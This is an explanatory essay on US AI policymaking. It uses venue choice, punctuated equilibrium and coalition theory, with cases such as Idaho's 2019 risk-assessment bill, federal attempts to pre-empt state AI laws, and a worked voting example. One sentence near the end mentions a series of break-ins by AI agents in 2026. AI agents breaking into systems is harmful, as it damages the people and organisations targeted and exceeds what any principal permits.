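In Colorado, the 2021 bill on insurance pricing passed on party lines and had no academic witnesses. A year later the legislature passed a stronger measure, a pause on purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, with some Republican support. Six academics had spoken or submitted testimony in favour. The only two witnesses against came from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. Because the bill covered schools as well as police, legislators didn't treat it purely as a crime bill.

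The Colorado comparison suggests that a measure can win over both parties without being weak. But the two bills differed in their witnesses, their subject and whether they regulated companies or the state's own agencies, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only enacted measures, so they could not observe bills that party conflict had killed.

Some of the agreement between the parties may have been shallow. Republicans may have accepted a duty to notify people because it prevented stronger rules, and Democrats because they saw it as a first step. In Illinois, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notification might give employers cover to use AI. Such support can disappear when someone proposes the next step.

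Evidence from Germany suggests that a new issue doesn't stay this open for long. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023) examined 1,035 statements about AI from newspapers, parliamentary debates and a government consultation between November 2017 and November 2019. At first, speakers in each setting stressed somewhat different problems and remedies. The three debates then grew more alike, which the researchers take as a sign that a distinct policy area was forming. Debates can grow more alike without people agreeing, and two years is a short time. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an advocate's choice of venue affects the discussion most while the issue is new.

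### Idaho's bill on risk-assessment tools

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk-assessment software is the clearest of the four cases because its successive texts survive. According to Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, the dispute began over bail, when a movement that included the state's supreme court wanted to end the constitutional right to bail and base release decisions on risk instead. Greg Chaney, a Republican member of the Idaho House, responded with House Bill 118, which he sponsored with Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democratic senator. They said they wanted to stop racial bias, KTVB reported at the time in *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*.

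The first text, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), banned the use of any such tool until somebody had shown that it was "free of bias". To meet that standard, a tool had to predict equally well for protected groups and for everyone else, with its errors balanced between them. The bill also opened the tools' documents to the public and stopped builders from using trade secrecy to withhold them from defendants.

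The bias test was harder to pass than it looks. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend or miss court if released, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags would reoffend or miss court, and it flags 80% of those who would. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would do neither, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%.

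The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when two groups' underlying rates differ, an imperfect tool can't give equally reliable warnings for both groups and also make errors equally often in both. On one natural reading of Idaho's test, no real tool could have passed, so the bill would have worked as a ban.

A ban would have suited the bail insurers in Jeff Clayton's American Bail Coalition. Jacobson and colleagues found that Clayton was central to drafting and amending the bill. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) also supported the bill, with amendments, because of concerns about racial bias, though the two organisations had almost nothing else in common. The state's association of criminal defence lawyers opposed the bill because its members hoped that risk assessment would replace a bail system they thought unfair to the poor.

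The bill got through by a narrow margin after a committee hearing where supporters shifted their argument from bias to transparency. On 27 February the House replaced the text, removing the bias test. Chaney himself moved the change, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019).

There are two explanations for this. Jacobson and colleagues stress the political appeal of transparency, which gave both sides something to support. Chaney writes that the users of the tools had more or less admitted they could not pass the test. He did not want to eliminate the tools, because he hoped researchers could improve them once they had the data. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires anyone to have been insincere about bias.

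The change also pleased some unexpected people. Chaney had thought the tools' builders would fight to keep their secrets, but John Arnold, whose organisation Arnold Ventures had developed a widely used tool, agreed that such tools were "too important to be black boxes". He added that private companies might leave the field if they couldn't protect their work, and that charities could build the tools instead.

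The House passed the new text by 66 votes to 2 on 4 March. Ten days later, Clayton's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (JURIST, 2019) still described the bill as requiring proof of freedom from bias. The Senate amended the bill and passed it 33 to 0, and the House approved the final version 60 to 0, according to LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019). The governor signed it on 28 March.

The final text, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), dropped the bill's main duty, a bias test, but expanded its transparency rules. It lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores and extends the limit on trade secrecy to civil cases. Courts are familiar with such rules, since each side already has a right to see much of the other's evidence, and the law belongs to Idaho's code of criminal procedure. A bias test would have needed statisticians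 to run it and an official to judge the results, and the bill hadn't created an office to do either.

The sponsors also changed what kind of bill it was. A witness from the ACLU described a 2017 lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed regulating the courtroom tools became interested, because they could now see the bill as one about how the state uses software and set aside their disagreements about crime.

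### The states and Washington

Since 2025, the main dispute over venues in American AI policy has been whether states may regulate AI at all. Companies that operate nationally prefer one set of rules, and many expect Congress to write lighter ones than the states would. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, would close all fifty state venues.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. But the Senate's rules restrict such bills to taxing and spending, so senators pursued the same goal by turning the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband.

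In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety. Blackburn then withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz also voted for removal because the deal had collapsed, so fewer than 99 senators opposed the idea of a ban.

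Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state's law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and agencies to consider withholding some federal funds. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones.

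This draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own purchase and use of AI. The exemption covered only the proposed legislation. The order didn't expressly protect those laws from the task force's lawsuits, though people often describe it as sparing child-safety laws.

Attempts to get an override through Congress continued in 2026 with a bipartisan House draft in June and a bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn. Congress had enacted neither by early December, and the three leading proposals on frontier AI would have left stronger state laws in place.

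The exemption gave state legislators a reason to focus on chatbots. A legislator with time for only one AI bill in a session might well prefer a subject that the White House had promised to leave alone. State legislators did introduce many bills on children and chatbots in 2026. But New York and California had both adopted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, before the order, and parents had already sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths, so more bills would probably have followed even without the exemption.

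The order also didn't stop states from working on frontier AI. About a week after Trump signed it, New York's governor signed a law on frontier developers' safety duties. A bill that covered child safety could still face federal opposition. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish plans for both public safety and child protection.

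The order's other exemptions can help separate the two explanations. The order also exempted state laws on government purchases of AI, a subject that gets little press coverage and has no bereaved parents pressing for action. If bills on that subject also became more common after December 2025, relative to bills on subjects the order did not exempt, legislators were probably responding to the exemption. If only the chatbot bills increased, the lawsuits and publicity are a better explanation. The sequence of events so far suggests the exemption encouraged a movement that was already under way.

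The exemption would matter much more if Congress wrote it into law. States could then regulate AI to protect children but perhaps not to prevent a catastrophe. Advocates of testing frontier models would have a strong incentive to call the tests a child-safety measure. A company could then ask a judge to decide, as in Vermont, whether child safety was the real purpose.

### The prediction

Theories of venue choice imply that an institution that takes up an AI issue will respond with the tools it already uses. A consumer protection committee would write disclosure rules for the state's attorney general to enforce. The Commerce Department, which already licenses exports, would turn to licences and export controls. A court would award damages, and NIST would publish guidance. This would happen even when the people who brought the issue to the institution wanted something else.

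To test this prediction fairly, a researcher would first list the tools in the laws or orders the institution had issued over the previous five years, and only then read its AI measure. Kingdon's prediction concerns the age of a remedy, whereas this one concerns its source. A licensing scheme copied from nuclear regulation would be old, but it would still count against this prediction if a consumer committee adopted it.

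Sponsors may, however, choose an institution because it has the policy tool they want. The match between institution and tool would then reflect their choice rather than the institution's effect. The most useful cases for separating the two are proposals that had to move for an unrelated reason, like the proposed ban on state AI laws that became a funding condition in the budget bill. If a proposal for mandatory testing moved from a technology committee to a children's committee and came out with the same tests and penalties, the institution would have mattered less than Baumgartner and Jones thought.

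## Long stability and sudden change: punctuated equilibrium

American nuclear policy hardly changed for two decades and then changed almost completely within a decade. Baumgartner and Jones came to think that many policies follow this pattern, which they called punctuated equilibrium. They took the term from biology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had proposed in 1972 that species stay much the same for very long periods and then change quickly.

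Older theories explained the stable periods well. Officials can't analyse every programme from scratch, so they take last year's budget and adjust it slightly, a habit political scientists call incrementalism. In 1966 Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky found that simple rules of this kind fitted most of the American agency budgets they studied. They also found some abrupt shifts but left them out of their model, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out. Baumgartner and Jones wanted a single theory that explained both the stable periods and the abrupt shifts.

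### Limited attention and policy monopolies

Punctuated equilibrium theory starts from Herbert Simon's observation that people can think consciously about only one thing at a time. Congress and the president, similarly, can debate only a few major issues at once. Governments leave nearly everything else to policy subsystems, so specialists in farm subsidies, aviation safety and thousands of other subjects can all work at the same time. These specialists bargain and adjust the rules a little, and few outsiders notice.

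When one group thoroughly dominates a subsystem, Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly. The group controls the institution that makes the decisions and benefits from a simple, widely accepted image that ties the policy to something people value, such as economic progress. As long as outsiders accept the image, they see no reason to get involved.

A monopoly can last even when evidence against it is plentiful. Jones and Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that Washington seldom lacks information. Agencies, academics, companies and campaigners supply far more than anyone can use, and the specialists in a subsystem tend to ignore whatever doesn't fit their understanding of the subject. When American officials thought of pesticides as a way to grow more food, for example, they treated damage to the environment as irrelevant. If Jones and Baumgartner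 are right, another report on the dangers of AI may have little effect on officials who think of AI policy as economic policy.

The specialists may still respond to complaints, perhaps with a study or a voluntary code that satisfies enough critics to reduce the pressure. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of process negative feedback. It works like a thermostat, which reverses changes in temperature.

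Federal AI policy never had a monopoly as tight as the one in nuclear power, because no single agency was in charge and states could pass their own laws. A federal override of state AI laws would bring AI policy closer to a monopoly, because Congress and whichever agency it chose would be the main venues left.

### Friction and positive feedback

Jones and Baumgartner use the word "friction" for the obstacles to reaching a decision. Some are mental, since somebody has to notice a problem, interpret it and devise a response. Others come from rules. For example, an ordinary bill in Congress usually needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature.

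Friction changes the size of a response as well as its speed. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year. A government with no friction would tighten its rules by one unit every year. A government that acts only when its rules are ten units behind would do nothing for nine years and then tighten them by ten units at once. Both would have the same rules after ten years, but the second would look paralysed for most of the decade and reckless at the end.

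Friction alone would produce a fairly regular rhythm of change. Real changes are less predictable because once a policy's image is in doubt, attention can attract more attention, as when critical news coverage of nuclear power and hearings on it each led to more of the other. This is positive feedback, in which a small change makes further change more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues compare it to a sandpile. Most grains that fall on the pile have little effect, but occasionally one sets off a landslide whose size has little to do with the size of the grain.

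American crime policy in the late 1960s is one of their examples. Newspaper stories about crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising, but Baumgartner and colleagues put more weight on how the three kinds of attention reinforced one another. They can't say which of the three mattered most. After 1968 the three measures stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to the specialists.

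The law lasted longer than the public alarm that led to it. It set up a federal agency to give states grants for law enforcement, and police departments received much of the money. President Johnson's own crime commission had argued in 1967 that fighting poverty, bad housing and unemployment was also a way of fighting crime. But by 1968, after several summers of riots, the dominant image was of disorder on the streets, and Congress designed the agency around that image. Congress abolished the agency in 1982, but the Justice Department still runs grant programmes descended from it.

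### Measuring the pattern

Public budgets are a good place to look for this pattern because they record spending in every area of policy over decades. Suppose officials adjusted spending in proportion to many small, independent signals, such as a few more patients or slightly worse roads. The central limit theorem implies that the yearly changes would then roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no extreme ones.

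Baumgartner and colleagues plotted the yearly percentage changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The graph had a tall, narrow centre because most categories barely changed in most years. It had fewer moderate changes than a bell curve and many more extreme ones. Statisticians call this excess of extreme values fat tails.

The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis. To calculate it, take each change's deviation from the average, d, and let n be the number of changes:

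kurtosis = n × Σd⁴ ÷ (Σd²)²

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the changes". A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with a higher kurtosis usually has a taller centre and fatter tails.

A hypothetical programme's budget changes 20 times. Nine changes are +1%, nine are −1%, one is +10% and one is −10%. The average change is zero, so each change equals its deviation from the average.

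- The squares add up to 18 × 1 + 2 × 100 = 218.
- The fourth powers add up to 18 × 1 + 2 × 10,000 = 20,018.
- The kurtosis is 20 × 20,018 ÷ 218², or 400,360 ÷ 47,524, which is about 8.4.

The sum of fourth powers is 20,018, and the two large changes account for 20,000 of it. The other 18 changes alone would have a kurtosis of exactly 1.

Ordinary kurtosis can mislead in small samples because a few extreme values affect it so much. If the 10% cut had been only 1%, the programme would have had one large change instead of two, but its kurtosis would have risen to about 12.7, because the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator.

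Researchers therefore often use L-kurtosis, which the statistician J. R. M. Hosking set out in 1990. It is calculated by ranking the changes from lowest to highest and combining them with weights that depend on rank, without raising anything to the fourth power. A normal distribution scores about 0.12, and the maximum is 1. The original 20 changes score about 0.51, and the version with only one large change scores lower, as expected, at about 0.29. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, add that L-kurtosis allows comparisons between institutions and periods.

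### The cross-national budget study

Jones and co-authors needed such a measure for *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), which compared budgets from several European and North American democracies. Some of the series were short, and a single unusual year could have distorted ordinary kurtosis. They found the tall centre and fat tails in both presidential and parliamentary systems, and at different levels of government. In most systems, increases were more punctuated than cuts. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones, and differences between countries corresponded to differences in their formal institutions.

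The "law" in the title was the stronger claim that budget changes follow a power law. Under a power law, doubling the size of a change divides its frequency by the same number, however large the change is. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, tested this on budget data that two of the co-authors had used in a later article. The data didn't rule out a power law, but two other fat-tailed distributions fitted about equally well. Only 60 of the 204 changes in overall spending were large enough to help decide between them. So budget changes do have fat tails, but nobody has shown that they follow a single law.

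Fat tails also don't prove that limited attention caused them. *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series*, a set of notes on statistics, warns against inferring a favourite mechanism from a curve that other mechanisms could also produce. Workman and Thomas found a possible example in West Virginia. They examined 18,834 budget changes in the state's 55 counties between 2012 and 2023 and found extreme punctuation in some prosperous counties and also in some very poor ones. The poor counties had little money to move around in most years, and when a state or federal grant arrived, their budgets could jump without any change in what local officials were paying attention to.

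A better test is whether institutions with more friction produce more punctuated results. Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that kurtosis rose with how hard it was to make a decision. Earlier American research had similarly found that news coverage, hearings and the introduction of bills were less punctuated than laws and budgets, which are harder to produce. Occasional grants wouldn't explain this pattern. But laws are also fewer in number, and going from one law to three is an increase of 200%, so small counts could explain some of the difference.

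How governments rank against each other also depends on the measure used. Workman and Thomas ranked their 55 counties by L-kurtosis, by the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality, used here for how unevenly change is spread) and by fitting a t-distribution. Counties moved only three or four places on average between the L-kurtosis and Gini rankings, but 14 or 15 places between either of those and the t-distribution ranking. A claim that one government is more punctuated than another therefore needs more care than the claim that governments in general are punctuated.

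### Shape without date or direction

This theory can be used to predict that large policy changes will be more common than a bell curve implies, but not when the next one will come in a particular area. Baumgartner and colleagues write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", although they expect one to be under way in some area of policy almost all the time.

The theory doesn't predict the direction of a change either. In the example of the 20 budget changes, the 10% increase and the 10% cut add the same amount to kurtosis. A federal licensing system for advanced models would be a punctuation, and so would a federal law that cancelled all state AI laws without replacing them.

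Wider attention can hurt advocates, though they often assume it will help them. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which found that a group that loses in a small venue may lose even more in a large one. After immigrants' rights organisations won in national courts, their opponents took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

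### Whose attention moves Congress

The theory's claims about attention are easier to examine for AI than its claims about policy, because people leave records of what they talk about. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, along with 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used keywords to sort them into three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. A message could belong to more than one frame.

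Schiff then checked whether the groups' attention rose and fell together from week to week. When public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized fluctuation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but the last two figures were not statistically significant. A similar rise in congressional tweets went with an increase of only about 2% in public tweets. A second model, which included the newspaper and looked at effects in later weeks, produced much the same results.

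The gap between 20% and 13% is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates, so the figures don't quite show that Congress listens to the public about money and ignores it about ethics. People who used the hashtag #AI were also not representative of Americans, and Schiff cautions that outside events could have influenced the public and Congress at the same time.

Congress did become much more interested in ethics during those years. The share of its AI tweets that used the ethics frame went from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to about 8%. Members must have got much of this interest elsewhere, perhaps from journalists, academics or campaign groups. This is mildly encouraging for advocates of an unpopular concern, since it suggests officials can take up a subject before most people online are talking about it.

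A tweet is also about the easiest thing for a member of Congress to produce. If Jones and Baumgartner are right about friction, tweets should follow public attention fairly closely, while laws should lag it by years. Schiff's results cover only tweets, and they predate both ChatGPT and the rise of AI safety as a separate frame.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

If attention is limited, extinction warnings might distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Critics of the extinction argument often say that they do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

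Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People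 in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, at least for the minutes after somebody reads a headline. It's weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate two dangers eight out of ten, but a committee with time for four hearings has to choose. In Congress, extinction could still crowd out bias, or child safety could crowd out extinction, even if no voter cared less about either.

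### State bills and federal laws

State legislatures have produced far more AI legislation than Congress. The broadest figures come from MultiState, a company that tracks state bills. There were fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had already introduced 1,561 bills, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026).

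Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports a separate count by a centre at New York University (NYU). The centre counted 109 AI laws enacted in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI bills introduced (broad count) | 634 | 1,208 | 1,561 by March |
| State AI laws enacted (broad count) | 99 | 144 | – |
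| State AI laws enacted (NYU count) | – | 159 | 109 by 1 July |
| Comprehensive federal AI laws | 0 | 0 | 0 by early December |

In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But the law firm Epstein Becker Green found in *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) that Congress had not acted on comprehensive AI legislation, and it still hadn't by early December.

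Friction is one plausible reason for the contrast. In most states a single party holds the governorship and both chambers, and few legislatures have a rule like the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of bills rose by 91% but the number of laws by only 45%, which would make sense if bills are much easier to introduce than to pass.

But the comparison is less impressive than it looks, because there are fifty state legislatures and one Congress. 144 laws in a year is an average of fewer than three per state.

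The totals also depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState found 1,208 for 2025. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 that year that concerned the private sector. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 210 measures likely to create direct duties for companies, of which 20 had passed. In Colorado, CAID (2026) lists 108 AI-related bills over the years, but AI is the main subject of only 38.

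The number of bills introduced may reflect a legislature's habits more than its intentions. AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later* compares New York, which considered 76 bills in the five most common subject areas in 2025 and passed few of them, with Texas, which considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. Texas and a few other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a small drop in new laws from 2025 to 2026 may mean very little.

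Most importantly, a count treats a law that sets up a study group as equal to one that lets a regulator block a dangerous model. Punctuated equilibrium is a claim about the size of policy changes, and no tracker measures size. Three years of data on one subject would also be far too little to calculate a useful kurtosis. The figures do show a burst of attention in the states while Congress passed very little. One would expect this pattern before a large federal change, but it would look the same if no change were coming.

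### The prediction

If Baumgartner and Jones are right, Congress will do little about advanced AI for a long time and then make a large change quickly. It will build the new law around whichever image of AI prevails at that moment. The agencies and duties the law creates will keep that image in place after public attention has moved on, as the crime grants did after 1968.

The prevailing image can change within a year. Early in 2026 it was largely about chatbots and children, at least in the states. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes legislators turning from broad frameworks to rules on particular products, and The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports 78 bills on chatbot safety in 27 states in January and February. By December, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, members of Congress were proposing to let the government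 block dangerous models. A large federal law passed in March might have created a regulator for chatbots, while one passed in December might have created a regulator for frontier developers. Either regulator would probably still have been operating years later, with staff trained for its original job.

To test the prediction, researchers would decide in advance what counts as a large change, such as a new regulator or binding duties on every frontier developer. They would identify the prevailing image from hearings and news coverage in the six months before the law passed, without looking at its final text. Five years later, they would check whether the main institutions and duties were still in place.

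Further years of inaction would be weak evidence for the theory, since they would also fit a Congress that never acts. A series of moderate AI laws, passed every year or two and each slightly stricter than the last, would count against the prediction. A large law based on an image that had hardly appeared in the hearings and coverage would also count against it, for example a strict licensing system for frontier models passed when nearly everyone was talking about jobs.

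## Coalitions built on children, jobs and data centres

A legislator who wants strict duties on frontier developers may find that most colleagues care more about chatbots, jobs or electricity bills. The legislator could write a bill that also gives those colleagues something they want. William Riker, who told the story of Senator Magnuson and the nerve gas, built a general theory of such moves. It explains why they can work and why the people who make them may not like the result.

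### Adding a second question

Riker called his subject heresthetics, a word he coined from a Greek verb for choosing. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it changes what people are voting on rather than what they think. Suppose 60 legislators want lower taxes and 40 want higher ones, so the 40 lose every vote on taxes. If 15 of the 60 care more about rural hospitals than about taxes, the 40 can propose a tax increase that pays for rural hospitals. They may then win 55 to 45 without anyone changing their mind.

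Riker's largest example, in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), was American slavery. For decades the Democrats won most national elections with the support of farmers in both North and South, while their opponents kept losing on economic policy. Those opponents did better once the main issue became whether slavery should spread to the western territories, because it divided northern and southern Democrats. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with about 40% of the popular vote. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and thought Riker had mistaken real disagreement for manipulation. People fought over slavery because they cared about it, however politicians used the issue.

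People who add an issue to a debate can't control how others use it. In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed an amendment denying the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 but then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194, so it never took effect. Riker believed some Republicans who opposed school aid had voted for the amendment to kill the bill, because they knew southern Democrats wouldn't accept the bill with the amendment in it. John Gilmour argued in 2001 that the bill probably lacked a majority even without the amendment.

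### A joint bill and its amendment

An invented example shows how a group can add a second question and win the vote, but not get most of what it wanted. A legislature has five blocs with one vote each. Every possible law has two scores, the first for how strict its duties on frontier developers are and the second for how much it protects children from chatbots. Present law scores (0,0). Each bloc has an ideal law and votes for whichever option is closer to that ideal.

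Distance here means straight-line distance. The safety bloc's ideal is (9,2), so its distance from present law is √(9² + 2²) = √85, or about 9.2.

| Bloc and its ideal law | Present law (0,0) | Frontier bill (8,0) | Joint bill (8,7) | Amended bill (2,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (9,2) | 9.2 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Child protection (1,8) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Families (2,7) | 7.3 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0 |
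| Industry (0,0) | 0 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Cautious (1,1) | 1.4 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 |

The safety bloc first proposes a bill that covers only frontier developers, at (8,0). Every other bloc is closer to present law than to this bill, so it loses 1 to 4. The safety bloc then adds child protection and proposes (8,7). The child-protection and families blocs think the duties on developers are much too strict, but they gain enough on their own subject to support the bill, which would beat present law 3 to 2.

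Before the final vote, somebody moves an amendment that keeps the child protection and cuts the developers' duties from 8 to 2. Every bloc except safety is nearer to (2,7) than to (8,7), so the amendment passes 4 to 1. The amended bill, with a quarter of the duties the safety bloc proposed, then beats present law 3 to 2. The safety bloc casts the deciding vote for the bill because its distance from the bloc's preferred position is 8.6, slightly less than the 9.2 for present law.

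The safety bloc could threaten to vote against any amended bill. If the child-protection and families blocs believed the threat, they would reject the amendment, because it would leave them with present law and both prefer the joint bill. But they have no reason to believe the threat, since the safety bloc would be voting against its own interests. A safety bloc that wanted no new child protection would be in a stronger position. With an ideal of (9,0), it would be 9.9 from the amended bill and 9.0 from present law, so it would vote no.

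Trying again later doesn't help either. Once (2,7) is law, a new bill to raise the developers' duties to 8 presents the same choice as the amendment did, and it loses 1 to 4 because the allies already have what they wanted.

A proposal at (1,4), with weaker child protection, would in turn beat (2,7) by 3 to 2, with votes from the industry, cautious and safety blocs. A proposal at (4,7) would beat (1,4) by 3 to 2, and (2,7) would beat (4,7) by 4 to 1, so the voting could go in a circle. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when people vote on two or more issues in this way, there is usually some sequence of votes that leads from any option to any other. The result then depends on who chooses the order of the votes and when the voting stops.

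The example rests on strong assumptions. The blocs are equal in size and never split. They weigh the two subjects equally, know exactly what each text would do, and vote on each question without thinking about the next. Nobody can trade votes on other bills, and there is no veto. Members can amend one half of the bill without changing the other. If the rules forbade amendments, the joint bill would pass as written. The scores are made up, so the example shows that a coalition can lose control in this way but not how often it does.

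Perhaps the most important assumption is that nobody's ideal law changes. People who favour broad coalitions think working together on AI will change what their allies want.

### The argument for broad coalitions

The simplest argument for a coalition is that the safety bloc loses 1 to 4 by itself. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public isn't paying attention to an issue, insiders and lobbyists mostly decide it, which in Washington favours the technology industry. They therefore think the safety movement needs the public, and that the public will respond more readily to other subjects than to extinction.

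Their message test is the main evidence for the second claim. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on their American respondents. On each of 15 screens, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Each person saw each message about three times.

Jobs and children ranked highest overall and existential risk lowest, but the results varied between groups. Although the paper's summary puts existential risk last in every demographic group, the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle overall and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording.

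This kind of test forces people to choose, so it ranks messages but doesn't measure how much any of them would persuade people. The focus groups give reason to doubt the jobs message in particular. Participants worried about losing work to AI but rarely thought of it as a matter for government, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues also try to show how a campaign about children could lead to rules that reduce catastrophic risk. Their example is suicides linked to chatbots, to which legislators might respond with safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. All four measures could later apply to other dangers. For instance, government-trained auditors who examine chatbots for harm to children could learn to examine models for other risks. Trippenbach and colleagues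 compare this process to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda, though they don't treat the comparison as a prediction.

They acknowledge that campaigns might stall at age limits, parental controls or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without giving officials any new ability to examine AI systems. To avoid this, they say, campaigners have to present each harm as evidence of a wider problem and keep pushing after the first law passes.

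That advice has the same problem as the voting example, where the allies lose interest after the first law. It works only if the campaign changes what the allies want. A parent who learns how little outside testing chatbots go through may come to want tests for other dangers too. This is plausible, but the message test provides no evidence either way, because it measured people's reactions only once.

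### The argument that simpler demands take over

Leicht expects the influence to run the other way. He thinks a popular movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies in general, because arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to keep a large membership. Those fears come with simpler demands, which would take over when the movement's leaders struggled to say what members should ask for on safety.

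He thinks AI safety is especially exposed to this for two reasons. First, useful policies change as the technology does, so a movement that had organised around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Second, nobody can see whether the risk is falling. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Without such a number, members of an AI safety movement may see a change of policy as a betrayal.

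A politician can also satisfy people demanding "AI regulation" with almost any AI law. Something similar happens in the voting example, where the amended bill passes partly because it still counts as action on AI.

Leicht also worries about credibility. He credits popular opposition with helping defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, and thinks it worked because senators believed it was spontaneous. If safety funders visibly organise the next wave, opponents can dismiss all of it as manufactured. Opponents can also use an awkward ally against a whole bill, as they did with the actors' union that backed SB 1047.

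He proposes separate groups instead, each speaking for a real constituency on a narrow subject, such as artists on copyright or unions on work. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that worked on legislation against sexual abuse images of children. Such groups can cooperate on particular bills and are harder to take over.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht and agree with him that a mass movement about AI safety is a bad idea. Both sides would start from concerns people already have, but they disagree about whether to join those concerns into one demand for regulating AI or to keep them apart. Keeping groups separate doesn't solve the problem in the voting example, because its five blocs are already separate. Those blocs need each other's votes, and each has a reason to drop the others' clauses.

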